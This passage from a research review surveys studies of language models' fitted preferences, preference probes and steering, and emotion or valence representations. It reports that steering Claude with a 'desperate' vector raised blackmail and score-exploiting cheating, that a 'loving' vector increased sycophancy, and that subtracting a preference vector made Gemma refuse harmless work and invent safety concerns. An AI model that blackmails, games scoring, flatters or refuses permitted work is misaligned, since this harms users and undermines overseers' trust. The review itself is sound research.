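where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the parrot has a mean utility of 1.2 and the property right has 0.2, each with a variance of 0.5. The difference is 1 and the square root is also 1, so the model picks the parrot with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. If both variances were 2, the probability would be Φ(0.5), or about 69%. The researchers chose the means and variances that best reproduced a model's choices, then checked them on pairs they had left out.

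The formula uses only the difference between the two means, so adding 10 to every mean would not change the predicted choices. The utilities therefore have no natural zero. They can show that the model ranks the parrot above the property right, but not whether it rates either one as good or bad.

Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle. Some of the preferences were disturbing. The utilities fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the model may deny this preference when asked directly.

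Some models also answered "A" whichever outcome came first. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) treats such answers as a response to surface form, not a preference. Mazeika and colleagues interpret them as indifference. GPT-4o always answered "A" when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. This supports indifference, at least for that model and that pair. Averaging over both orders counts "always A" as a 50% preference, and doing so made the utilities better at predicting other choices.

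Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's fitted utility from a model's activations while it read the outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did, and the researchers conclude that the models contain representations of utility. But larger models also represent more detail about what an outcome involves, such as whether a child is saved. The probes could predict choices better in larger models by using only those details, even if the models didn't represent utility.

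### Are the preferences stable?

A utility function can fit a model's choices among one set of options but fail to fit its choices when the options change slightly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by writing seven versions of an outcome, from least to most desirable. For example, the versions might run from a slight loosening of press censorship to its complete abolition. If a model compares each version with the same unrelated outcome, it should choose the better versions at least as often as the worse ones.

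The researchers used 100 series and 30 unrelated outcomes, which gave 3,000 curves for each model. The share of curves that never dropped as the versions improved ranged from about 10% to 80%, and it didn't rise steadily with model size. Letting OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models reason before choosing raised their share by 17 to 33 percentage points. When the models compared two versions of an outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, so they could recognise the order.

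A model that makes the same choice for all seven versions passes this test, because its curve is flat and never drops. The headline scores include these flat curves, so the second column of figures below gives the share of curves in which choices followed the order of the versions to a statistically significant degree.

| Model | Curves that never drop | Curves with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|
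| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 before post-training | 10.1% | 87.4% |

In these five cases, the models that did best on the first measure did worst on the second. Ajayi and colleagues note that the curves for Claude Opus 4.6 are unusually flat. The main score therefore partly rewards a model for ignoring the differences between versions. A single small dip also makes a curve fail, although a curve that never drops usually fitted the results closely (the average R² was 0.93). The models' preferences are probably orderly when the differences are large and unreliable when they are small.

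Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether a model has only one ranking of options. If a model has a single ranking with equal noise on every option, and it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, then it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Seven open models broke this rule too often for sampling noise to explain. In a moral dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

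Mazeika and colleagues' formula can accommodate some violations, because it allows the utilities of some outcomes to be noisier than others. It can't produce a cycle like that one, however, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Several rankings can produce a cycle together. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings at random on each occasion:

| Ranking used | Best | Middle | Worst |
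|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

A beats B in two of the three rankings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. Each ranking is consistent, but the choices form a cycle. Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures of rankings like this often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

The different rankings may not reflect different values. It took about three rankings to describe Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about which of two American cities has more people. Because that question has a correct answer, those rankings are more likely to be different ways of guessing than different preferences, and the same could be true of some rankings in the moral dilemmas. Either way, a single fitted utility is a problem for anyone training a probe, because it may be an average that corresponds to nothing in the model.

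Even a stable preference may have little influence outside the questions that reveal it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models competitive writing and translation tasks and told each one that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Other models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake. Entries written for outcomes the model ranked high beat entries written for outcomes it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

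The models could have done better work, since entries written with an added appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time. The promised outcomes also affected their work, as entries written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. Finer differences in utility, such as between two nationalities, had no detectable effect. These utilities predict a model's forced choices, but they are poor evidence that it will work towards the outcomes it chooses.

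### Predicting which task a model chooses

Gilg and colleagues studied choices that are closer to a model's ordinary work. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time, and each model chose one and carried it out. The 6,000 tasks included real requests from users, competition mathematics and requests for harmful help. They converted the choices into utilities with the formula Mazeika and colleagues used. When Gemma was in its default role as a helpful assistant, its favourite tasks included writing a comic story, and its least favourite included bribing a company's employees for leaks.

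The researchers then presented each task alone, recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt, and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from them. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training and tested the probe on it, the correlations were about 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen. The direction the probe found is the preference vector.

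To check that the probe was not just recognising subject matter, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the same utilities from the output of a text encoder with 8 billion parameters. In both models, the preference vector predicted the utilities better than the encoder probe did, and by a wider margin on unseen topics. An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used a simpler encoder and reported correlations on unseen topics of 0.82 for the probe on Gemma and 0.35 for the probe on the encoder.

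Still, a substantial part of the prediction can be made without the model that makes the choice. At the end of the user's message, the encoder's probe separated harmful requests from benign ones better than the preference vector did. The encoder learned from human writing and may also represent which requests people consider acceptable, so it isn't a purely descriptive baseline.

A more direct test is to change the model's preferences while keeping the task the same. Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "You hate cheese" and measured the changes in the probe's score and the model's choices. In a harder version, they told the model to like a subject but find a kind of work tedious, then used tasks that combined the two, such as a mathematics problem about cheese. Across the affected tasks, changes in the score correlated with changes in choice at 0.88.

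In another test, they gave the model two versions of a ten-sentence biography that differed in one sentence, which said the character found a subject either fascinating or dull. They ranked 50 tasks by how much higher each scored with the "fascinating" version than with the "dull" one. The task on that subject came first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Both versions mention the subject, so a probe that detected only whether the task matched the subject would not have distinguished them.

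### Changing the choice

The researchers steered Gemma's choice by adding the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. As they varied the steering strength, the probability that Gemma chose a given task moved from about 1% to about 99%. They extended the range of strengths slightly after seeing the first results, so the exact end points are exploratory, but an effect this large doesn't depend on them.

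The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer. Steering worked best between layers 17 and 26 of Gemma's 62, while the probe predicted utilities best between layers 26 and 35. In the earlier write-up, steering with a direction from layer 31 moved choices by only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where Gemma had no strong preference. A random direction there had almost no effect.

Steering only one of the two tasks changed the chance of choosing it by about 50 percentage points in total. When both tasks were benign, nearly all of this change came from subtracting the vector, and adding it left the chance at about 50%. When at least one task was harmful, adding and subtracting the vector had effects of similar size. Adding the vector to a benign task may change little because the assistant is already willing to do almost any benign task. With an evil persona, adding it to a benign task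 increased the chance of choosing that task to more than 70%, which fits this explanation.

Steering barely worked on Qwen, even though the probe was more accurate there than on Gemma. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, the largest change was about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma, and much stronger steering didn't help. Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, which may make it harder to steer with a single direction. So far, the evidence that the preference vector influences choices comes only from Gemma.

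Gemma also doesn't need the vector to choose. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from every token, 98 to 99% of the choices stayed the same, so the model presumably has other ways to reach them. When they removed random directions instead, only 75 to 96% stayed the same. This is odd, because a random direction shouldn't contain anything in particular. It may overlap with a few unusually large coordinates, which is a possible confound in Xu and colleagues' experiments too. After removing the vector, Gilg and colleagues could train a new probe that predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics but much worse on unseen ones.

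Activation patching suggests where Gemma stores its choice. The researchers ran a pair of tasks in one order, saved the activation at the token that ends the user's message, and copied it into a run with the order reversed. This flipped 57% of Gemma's choices. On a smaller set, patching flipped 84% of choices, but only 31% when they replaced both tasks in the second run with unrelated ones. The activation therefore seems to encode both the position of the chosen task and something about the task itself. Steering works in earlier layers than patching does, so Gemma may rate the tasks as it reads them and then store its choice at the end of the message.

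### The preferences of a character

A prompt can give a model a persona with very different preferences. One persona in the study, Damien Kross, enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. With this persona, Gemma's task utilities ran opposite to the default assistant's.

The researchers used the assistant's preference vector to score harmful and benign requests, each with a reply already written for the model. Benign requests scored higher for the assistant, while harmful requests scored higher for the evil persona. The text encoder's scores didn't flip. The reversal in the vector's scores is some of the best evidence that it represents an evaluation, because only the character changed.

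The gap between harmful and benign requests reversed only on Gemma, at the end of the model's reply. It only shrank at the end of the user's message on Gemma and at both points on Qwen. The vector's scores for true and false statements also change with the persona, so the vector may not be specific to preference.

Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on each of seven characters, including the assistant, a mathematician and a slacker, and tested it on the other six. As a baseline, they used the training character's utilities to predict the test character's. The probe did better than this baseline for all 42 ordered pairs, so it picked up at least part of how the test character's preferences differed from the training character's. Its average correlation with the test character's utilities was about 0.44.

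The transfer is far from complete. When neither character was the assistant, the probe's predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the preferences of the character it was trained on, but only at 0.43 with those of the character it was tested on. A probe trained on the mathematician and applied to the slacker still tends to rank tasks more like the mathematician than the slacker. Gilg and colleagues described the representation as "largely shared across personas" in an earlier abstract, but the October 2026 version of the paper makes the weaker claim that some preference information transfers.

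Steering transferred across personas better than prediction did. Adding the assistant's vector to one task and subtracting it from the other almost completely controlled Gemma's choices under every persona tested. With open-ended questions, the same vector made the evil persona more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the assistant was. The vector therefore seems to strengthen whatever the current character favours, rather than push the model towards a fixed set of values.

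Results were mixed for characters trained into a model's weights. A probe from an ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B predicted the preferences of 11 fine-tuned characters better than the ordinary version's own preferences did. But when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's. A probe built on the helpful assistant could therefore miss the preferences of a model that training had made malicious.

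### Preference or obedience?

A signal for what the instructions call for could produce many of the same results. Gilg and colleagues offer several arguments against this reading.

Steering can make the evil persona choose a helpful task. If the vector represented general compliance with the persona prompt, adding it to any task should have made the evil persona more likely to pick the harmful one. Instead, it made the persona more likely to pick whichever task it was added to. This rules out a general compliance signal, but the vector could still label a task as the one the prompt calls for. Adding that label to a helpful task would also make the model choose that task under any persona.

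They also point out that they trained the probe on the default assistant without a persona prompt, and that a prompt to love mathematics and hate cheese doesn't determine what to do with a mathematics problem about cheese. The probe still tracked how the model resolved that conflict. The fine-tuned Llama characters are stronger evidence because no prompt described their tastes, but transfer to them could be weak. For a character trained to give subtly harmful advice, the probe's correlation with the character's preferences was 0.25, although the ordinary model's preferences had a correlation of −0.14 with them.

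Strong steering in either direction also made Gemma less cooperative. Subtracting the vector made the model refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns. Adding it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, but also made the model turn down some work as beneath it. If the vector were a signal for obedience, adding it should not produce that kind of refusal.

These results make simple obedience unlikely, but the vector may still represent what would be appropriate for this character in this situation. An experimenter could test this by telling the model to choose a low-scoring task without giving it any reason to like the task. A person with a strict manager might do a dull job and still prefer an interesting one. Similarly, if the vector represents preference, the task's score should stay low even when the model chooses it. If the score rises when the model is told to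 choose the task, the vector is closer to representing "what I should pick here".

The evidence best fits a model that represents the preferences of the character it is playing, using machinery that is partly shared across characters. The vector's scores change when the character changes, so it doesn't represent one set of preferences that the model has in every role. The assistant's preferences are also unlikely to persist underneath every character. After the researchers accounted for the preferences of both characters in a test, what remained in the probe's predictions resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the assistant's.

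### A preference probe that fell from 95% to 65%

Studies of choices between pairs can go wrong in ways that ordinary accuracy checks don't catch. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested whether the activations of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a close relative of the looped model in Kirin's study of logic questions, reveal which of two replies a person preferred. In the first version, a linear probe had an accuracy of 84.5%, and a small network that read the same activations did better still, at 95.2%. The third version, from November 2026, gives 61.5% for the probe and 64.7% for the network.

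The network had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and the original test always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin reran that test, accuracy was 94.9%, but it fell to 19.2% when the preferred reply came second. For example, suppose a positive score means "pick the first reply" and the network adds 1.26 to every score. If the preferred reply comes first but the network's assessment of the content favours the other reply by 0.5, the total is still 0.76, so the network picks the preferred reply despite misjudging the content.

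| Order | Content | Bonus for the first reply | Total | Reply picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply first | −0.5 | +1.26 | +0.76 | Preferred |
| Preferred reply second | +0.5 | +1.26 | +1.76 | Rejected |

The original test would count this pair as correct. Taking half the difference between the two totals removes the bonus and gives −0.5, which means the network favoured the wrong reply. Scoring every pair this way, in both orders, gives the corrected 64.7%.

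The linear probe had a different problem. Kirin turned each pair into two examples, the difference between the two replies' activations and that difference with its signs reversed. The original split could put one in the training set and the other in the test set, and a linear probe that has learned the first automatically gets the second right. Keeping both examples in the same set removes this advantage.

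A third error lowered the score. The second version of the paper cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differ. This made about 8% of the test pairs identical, and the scoring rule counted all of them as wrong. That version reported 56.5% for the linear probe. The corrected results are weak but better than always picking the longer reply, which is right 51.8% of the time.

Gilg and colleagues' probe avoids the bias towards the first option because it processes each task separately. Similar tasks could appear in both its training and test sets, but that overlap can't explain its accuracy on whole topics excluded from training. Kirin's lower figures don't contradict theirs, because the two studies predicted different kinds of choices. Kirin's probes predicted a person's choice between two replies to the same request, and people often disagree about which reply is better,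 while Gilg and colleagues predicted the model's own choices among very different tasks.

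## Do good and bad internal states change what a model chooses?

The preference studies gave models a choice between tasks or outcomes. To study internal states, researchers tell a model that an option will hurt, or push its activations towards those it has when processing text about distress, and then record what it chooses. Good and bad states should influence choice, but a model trained on a lot of text about pain can choose what a person would choose without being in any comparable state.

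### Giving up points to avoid pain

Keeling and colleagues (2024) report an early experiment of this kind in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* In their game, a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. They tell the model to maximise its points, but add that picking 3 will also cause a moment of pain, which they either rate from 1 to 10 or describe in terms ranging from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In another version, they say that picking 2 will bring pleasure. The pain is "stipulated", meaning that it is mentioned in the prompt and nothing else happens.

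In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) report that several models in the original study sometimes gave up points, and the trade-offs grew with the stated intensity. They looked for the source of such choices inside Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, after running the game 50 times at each intensity to see how this model plays.

| What the prompt adds | Picked 2 | Picked 3 |
|---|---|---|
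| Nothing | 0% | 100% |
| Pain for picking 3, as a number | 99.2% | 0% |
| Pain for picking 3, in words | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Pleasure for picking 2, as a number | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| Pleasure for picking 2, in words | 0.25% | 99.25% |

Gemma seems to follow a rule here instead of weighing points against feelings. It gave up a point to avoid even the mildest pain, so its choices could hardly vary with intensity. For pleasure, the format (a number or a word) mattered more than the intensity. Gemma usually gave up a point for a pleasure rated 1 out of 10, but almost never for one described as "exhilarating". If it had chosen based on an internal estimate of how good the pleasure would be, it should have given up the point more often for the exhilarating one.

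Bianco and Shiller trained linear probes on the first 16 of Gemma's 42 layers. A probe at the end of the prompt distinguished pain from pleasure perfectly (AUC of 1) from the first or second layer onwards. This is very early for anything like an evaluation. The two kinds of prompt differ in little besides the word "pain" or "pleasure", so recognising that word is enough to tell them apart, and a single layer of attention can carry information about it to the end of the prompt.

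The researchers compared the probe with a program that only counts words and pairs of words. The program had an AUC of 0.259, which is worse than guessing, or 0.741 with its scores reversed. They conclude that surface wording carries some of the signal, but much less than the activations do. But a working word counter should separate these prompts perfectly, because the two sets use different words for the feeling. The low score suggests a fault in the comparison, and doesn't show that the activations contain information beyond the words.

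The probes' test was also easy, because Bianco and Shiller fitted and scored them on the same 36 prompts, covering 18 intensities of pain and 18 of pleasure. Each activation has thousands of numbers, so a linear probe could separate that few prompts under almost any labels. Bianco and Shiller therefore treat the result as evidence that the information is accessible, not that Gemma has a variable for valence independent of wording. The probes also predicted the numerical intensity fairly well (R² up to 0.87), but the prompt states that number, and Gemma's choices hardly depended on it.

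The causal tests are more informative, though their results are weak. Bianco and Shiller subtracted the mean activation for pain prompts from the mean for pleasure prompts, then added the resulting direction at the last token in layer 15. They measured the margin, which is the model's score for "2" minus its score for "3".

| Steering | Margin | Probability of 2, if only 2 and 3 count |
|---|---|---|
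| Strongest towards pain | −0.31 | 42% |
| None | 1.25 | 78% |
| Strongest towards pleasure | 2.19 | 90% |

These shifts required steering at a strength of 200, and strengths of 1 or 2 had no effect. Steering the attention output in layer 14 worked better, moving the margin by about 2 either way, but steering with the same kind of direction in layer 13 had the opposite effect. The researchers didn't compare the direction with random directions, which is a serious gap when the steering is this strong.

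It is also unclear what result would have supported their hypothesis. The pain prompts attach pain to 3 and the pleasure prompts attach pleasure to 2, so both give a reason to pick 2. If steering turned the pain in a pain prompt into pleasure, 3 would become more attractive and the margin in favour of 2 should fall. In a pleasure prompt, steering further towards pleasure should raise that margin. A representation of the promised feeling therefore doesn't predict a general shift towards 2.

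In two further tests, Gemma showed little sign of relying on this information at that point. Replacing the whole activation with the average from pain prompts or from pleasure prompts left the margin at 1.25. Removing only the pain-pleasure direction lowered the margin by 0.125. Bianco and Shiller suggest that the relevant computation is spread over many parts of the model, but the results fit just as well with a choice that doesn't depend on the direction at all.

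### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied emotions in a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found much clearer effects on behaviour. They recorded the model's activations as it read short stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the stories itself, according to *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026). The vector for an emotion is the mean activation over its stories minus the mean over the stories about the other emotions.

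The researchers found that the dimension along which the 171 vectors differ most correlates with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (r = 0.81). Joy and contentment are towards one end, and fear and sadness are towards the other. Williams recounts that raising the dose from safe to dangerous in a prompt about taking Tylenol, a painkiller, for a sore back moved the activations along this dimension. Only the dose changed, so the activations must have reflected what the number implied.

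That control is important because word associations can explain much of the rest. The researchers had told the story writer not to name the emotion or use synonyms for it, but a story about grief can avoid the word "grief" and still mention a funeral. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested whether such a ban is enough, using new stories and static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur together. The average of the vectors for a story's words, which ignores word order, was enough to identify its emotion, including for new topics. However, this method can't reproduce the Tylenol result or explain what happens when researchers steer the model.

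Steering changed what Claude did, as well as the emotional tone of its writing. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to blackmail someone who stood in the way of its goals, and to cheat on tasks by exploiting flaws in how they were scored. Adding the "loving" vector made it more sycophantic. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also lists changes in the model's preferences among the effects of steering.

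It is less clear that pleasantness matters. Adding the "happy" vector and adding the "sad" vector both made blackmail less likely, and Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that positive or negative valence alone doesn't drive it. They steered only along the vectors for particular emotions, not along the dimension that matched pleasantness. Valence should make a model seek more or less of something, but Williams finds little evidence that this dimension does. Blackmail might count as an attempt to remove an obstacle, but the effects of "happy" and "sad" don't follow the pattern we would expect from pleasure and displeasure.

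The vectors may represent situations rather than emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* proposes that emotion words partly describe a person's circumstances, and that the vectors represent this part of their meaning. For example, stories about desperate people often involve a deadline and a lack of good options. A vector built from them could represent "no acceptable options left", and a model in that situation might cheat because it has found no other way to finish. The steering results can't distinguish this explanation from a functional emotion, since both predict more cheating.

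Claude uses one set of vectors for whoever is speaking and another for the other speaker. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it reuses both sets for users, characters in stories and the assistant, with no set reserved for the assistant. They say that the model represents emotion concepts that affect its behaviour, and they call this "functional emotions" without claiming that the model feels anything.

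### Rating conversations as happy or sad

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) starts from models' own judgements. The researchers, several of whom had worked on Mazeika and colleagues' study of utilities for outcomes, applied the same method to conversations. They put two transcripts in a model's context, labelled as conversations the model had taken part in, and asked, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" They tested 56 models, and also used images and audio clips.

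They added a zero point to the fitted utilities, so that a negative score means a bad experience and not just a worse one. The Center for AI Safety gives average scores for common kinds of interaction, including these:

| Interaction | Score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Doing tedious tasks | −0.33 |
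| Helping with deception or fraud | −1.13 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| User attempting a jailbreak (a trick to bypass safety rules) | −1.63 |

The researchers compared the scores from paired choices with several other measures. In one, the model rated a single conversation from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy). Williams reports that, across 42 models, the average correlation between these ratings and the paired-choice scores was 0.47, so either measure accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other. Agreement was higher in larger and more capable models. The paired-choice scores also predicted when models would use a button to end a conversation.

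Several imperfect measures are more convincing than one when they agree, and *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) makes this agreement one of its three tests for attributing such a state to a model. But measures can also agree because something other than the state influences them all. The ratings and the paired choices both come from asking the model about happiness in words, and a person who read the transcripts could guess that an assistant would be happier discussing a poem than receiving threats. Larger models are better at this kind of guess, so their answers to the two questions should agree more whether or not they have such a state.

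Ending a conversation is better evidence than describing it, because the model is acting. But developers train assistants to refuse jailbreaks and fraud, so an assistant that ends such conversations might be avoiding an unpleasant state or following its training.

The researchers also trained a linear probe on the activations of 12 open models. It predicted 82.9% of the paired choices, compared with 84.6% for the utilities fitted directly to those choices. They conclude from this that the scores are not just an artefact of the text a model produces. Like Mazeika and colleagues' probes, though, this one could rely on details of what happened instead of any rating of how good or bad it was.

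The researchers also optimised inputs, which they call "euphorics", to win the paired comparison. The optimisation used only the models' choices, but the resulting inputs also raised the models' happiness ratings and made their replies more cheerful. The Center for AI Safety interprets this as evidence that all three measures reflect a shared underlying quantity. One euphoric text, written for Qwen 2.5 72B, describes sunlight, fresh bread and grass beneath bare feet, which people enjoy but a language model never encounters. The shared quantity could therefore be how pleasant a text sounds to a human reader.

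In the project's most quoted comparison, larger models score lower on a happiness index than smaller models from the same developer. The index is the share of interactions that a model does not rate as *confidently* negative. Larger models may score lower because they are less happy, or because they answer more consistently. More consistent answers would make more of a model's mildly negative ratings count as confident, which would lower its index even if its average ratings stayed the same.

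### Attaching a state to a meaningless place

Asking models about their states leaves most of these alternatives open. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) instead adapts a method from animal research, in which an experimenter puts an animal into a good or bad state in one of two places and later observes which place it prefers. Berg and Kaiser steer a model while it "visits" one of two meaningless zones, then switch the steering off and ask it to choose between the zones.

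They built their steering vector from short first-person passages by Claude Sonnet 4.6. There were 56 passages for each of four positive states (contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity) and four negative ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread). The passages mostly describe situations, such as code that compiles on the first try or a pan that burns while someone is at the door. Another 96 passages were emotionally neutral. The vector is

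v = (mean activation over positive passages − mean over negative passages), minus any part that lies along the ten main dimensions of variation in neutral text

The subtraction removes patterns that reflect ordinary differences between texts more than emotion. Berg and Kaiser add v at the model's middle layer, multiplied by a dose between −1 and +1. A full dose is the strongest they tested that kept the output coherent and shifted its tone as intended. The study mainly uses OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in which the added vector is 30% as large as a typical activation.

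Each session goes through the same steps:

1. The program picks two labels at random, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and randomly makes one of them the steered zone.
2. The user tells the model that it is in one of the zones and asks for a few sentences about its experience there. This happens six times for each zone.
3. Steering is on while the model reads and answers the messages about the steered zone, and off for the other zone.
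4. With steering off, the user asks in which zone the model would like to continue.

Berg and Kaiser measure the choice on a logarithmic scale:

margin = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

A margin of zero means the model is equally likely to choose either zone, and a positive margin means it favours the steered zone. In 300 sessions with OLMo, the margin rose with the dose. Part of the reason is probably that steering also changed what the model wrote. It described heavy silence and flickering lights under negative steering, and birdsong and a forest path under positive steering. Those descriptions were still in the conversation when the model chose, so it could have used them to pick the nicer place.

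### Removing the words from the explanation

Berg and Kaiser use the way language models store intermediate results to separate the effect of the words from any other effect. For every token, the attention part of each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. ("Value" is a technical term here, unrelated to how good something is.) When the model processes a new token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to determine how much to take from each earlier position, then adds up the values in those proportions. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the program saves them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, instead of recomputing them.

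Steering changes the activations from which later layers compute keys and values, which the model stores in its cache. After steering stops, the model processes new tokens normally but still attends to the altered entries. Discarding the cache and rerunning the model on the same transcript without steering produces a cache for the same text without the effects of steering.

| Experiment | Steering while the model wrote the text | Steering while building the cache | What can affect the choice |
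|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | Yes | Yes | Words and hidden state |
| Same text, processed again | Yes | No | Words |
| Fixed text | No | Yes | Hidden state |

The hidden effect is the margin in the first row minus the margin in the second. When the model processed the text again without steering, it still showed a preference that rose with the dose, but the preference was generally stronger with the original cache. The words therefore explain only part of the preference.

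This comparison leaves two other explanations open. The steered cache might only strengthen the effect of emotional words, or the model might prefer a zone where its activations match the text. In the fixed-text experiment, Berg and Kaiser therefore had the model write all the descriptions without steering. They added the vector only when they processed the finished text to build the cache, and only for the steered zone. In 160 sessions with OLMo, the choice again moved with the dose by a similar amount.

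One published session shows the size of the effect. OLMo had described Zone W6 as warm and cosy and Zone H0 as sterile, so it already favoured W6, by a margin of 1.78. A full positive dose on the W6 text raised the margin to 3.53. If only the two zones count, the probability of choosing W6 rose from about 86% to 97%. The same shift of 1.75 would raise an even chance to about 85%. The choice did not change in this session. Most of the published results are margins, which show how strongly the model favoured a zone more directly than how often its choice changed.

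### Seven models and several controls

Berg and Kaiser found a robust effect in five of the seven models they tested: OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B. The effect was not robust in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Size and family don't explain the difference, since the smaller Qwen3-14B showed the effect. The pattern was less consistent across models when they wrote under steering than in the fixed-text experiment.

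Gemma may have failed to show the effect because Berg and Kaiser steered it at layer 31. Gilg and colleagues controlled Gemma's choice between tasks best by steering at layers 17 to 26, and much less well at layer 31. Gemma also received the weakest full dose of the seven models, and tended to avoid a zone after almost any strong steering. Steering at earlier layers would show whether Gemma lacks the effect or the experiment failed to detect it.

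Random vectors of the same size had much smaller effects, centred near zero, but they are a rather lenient comparison because they don't represent any particular concept. Berg and Kaiser therefore also built vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. In the five models with a robust effect, these vectors changed the choice less than the valence vector did. Some shifted the margin the same way regardless of the direction in which the researchers applied them, which suggests that steering itself had an effect.

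The researchers also asked which zone the model would avoid. If the steering had only made the zone's name easier to produce, the model would have named it more often in answer to both questions. In every model that had shown an effect with the original question, the effect reversed. Half the difference between the two questions' margins gives a combined measure that cancels any general tendency to name the steered zone. On this measure, the valence vector had a larger effect than the strongest of 24 random vectors in all seven models. The combined result is weaker evidence for Qwen3-32B, where the whole effect came from the question about avoiding, and for Gemma, where the effect shrank at the largest doses.

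Steering could also have damaged the model's memory of a zone, so Berg and Kaiser asked for an exact copy of an earlier passage. Most models were about as accurate with strong steering as without it, but Gemma and Mistral were clearly less accurate at large doses. The hidden effect remained when each visit had no description, only the zone's name and an empty reply. The valence vector still moved the choice in all seven models, and in all but Gemma its effect was larger than any random vector's.

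These controls make it hard to attribute the result to visible text or general disruption, but the vector may still act as a description of the zone. It comes from human passages about pleasant and unpleasant situations, so adding it to the tokens about a zone may have much the same effect as inserting the word "pleasant", even though the text stays the same. The model could then choose the zone for the same reason that it chooses one with birdsong.

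Gilg and colleagues also steered the tokens of an option without changing its text, but their vector came from the model's own choices. A vector built from emotional writing isn't derived from choices, so its effect on choice is a real finding. Prompting the model to play a character with unusual tastes, such as someone who loves gloomy places, could help show what the vector represents. If it represents a zone as pleasant, positive steering should make this character less likely to choose that zone. If it represents the zone as good for whoever is choosing, positive steering should still make the character more likely to choose it.

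### Whose state is it?

Berg and Kaiser ran a version in which someone else, Maya, visits the zones. The transcripts describe the experience in each zone as hers, and they steered the model only during those descriptions. The model then chose a zone for itself. If the original effect depended on the model's own past state, steering during Maya's visits should have affected its choice much less.

Steering Maya's visits had about as much effect as steering the model's own. The ratio of the first effect to the second was 1.08 in OLMo-2-32B, 1.01 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B. Other wordings of the question gave ratios between 0.64 and 1.22, and no model consistently gave more weight to its own visits.

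The models distinguished the visitors somewhat when both appeared in the same conversation. In that setup, steering Maya's visits moved the model's own choice 88% as much as steering the model's own visits in OLMo, and 80% as much in Qwen2.5. When the researchers asked which zone Maya would choose, steering her visits had the larger effect. But in OLMo, random vectors also had a larger effect when applied to the visits of whoever was choosing, so the difference may reflect only which passages the model treats as relevant.

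The researchers then asked the model to predict which zone Sam, who had never been to either, would choose. The steering moved this prediction at least as much as it moved the model's own choice. A person who had felt miserable in a room for no apparent reason would have no reason to expect a stranger to avoid it unless they thought something was wrong with the room.

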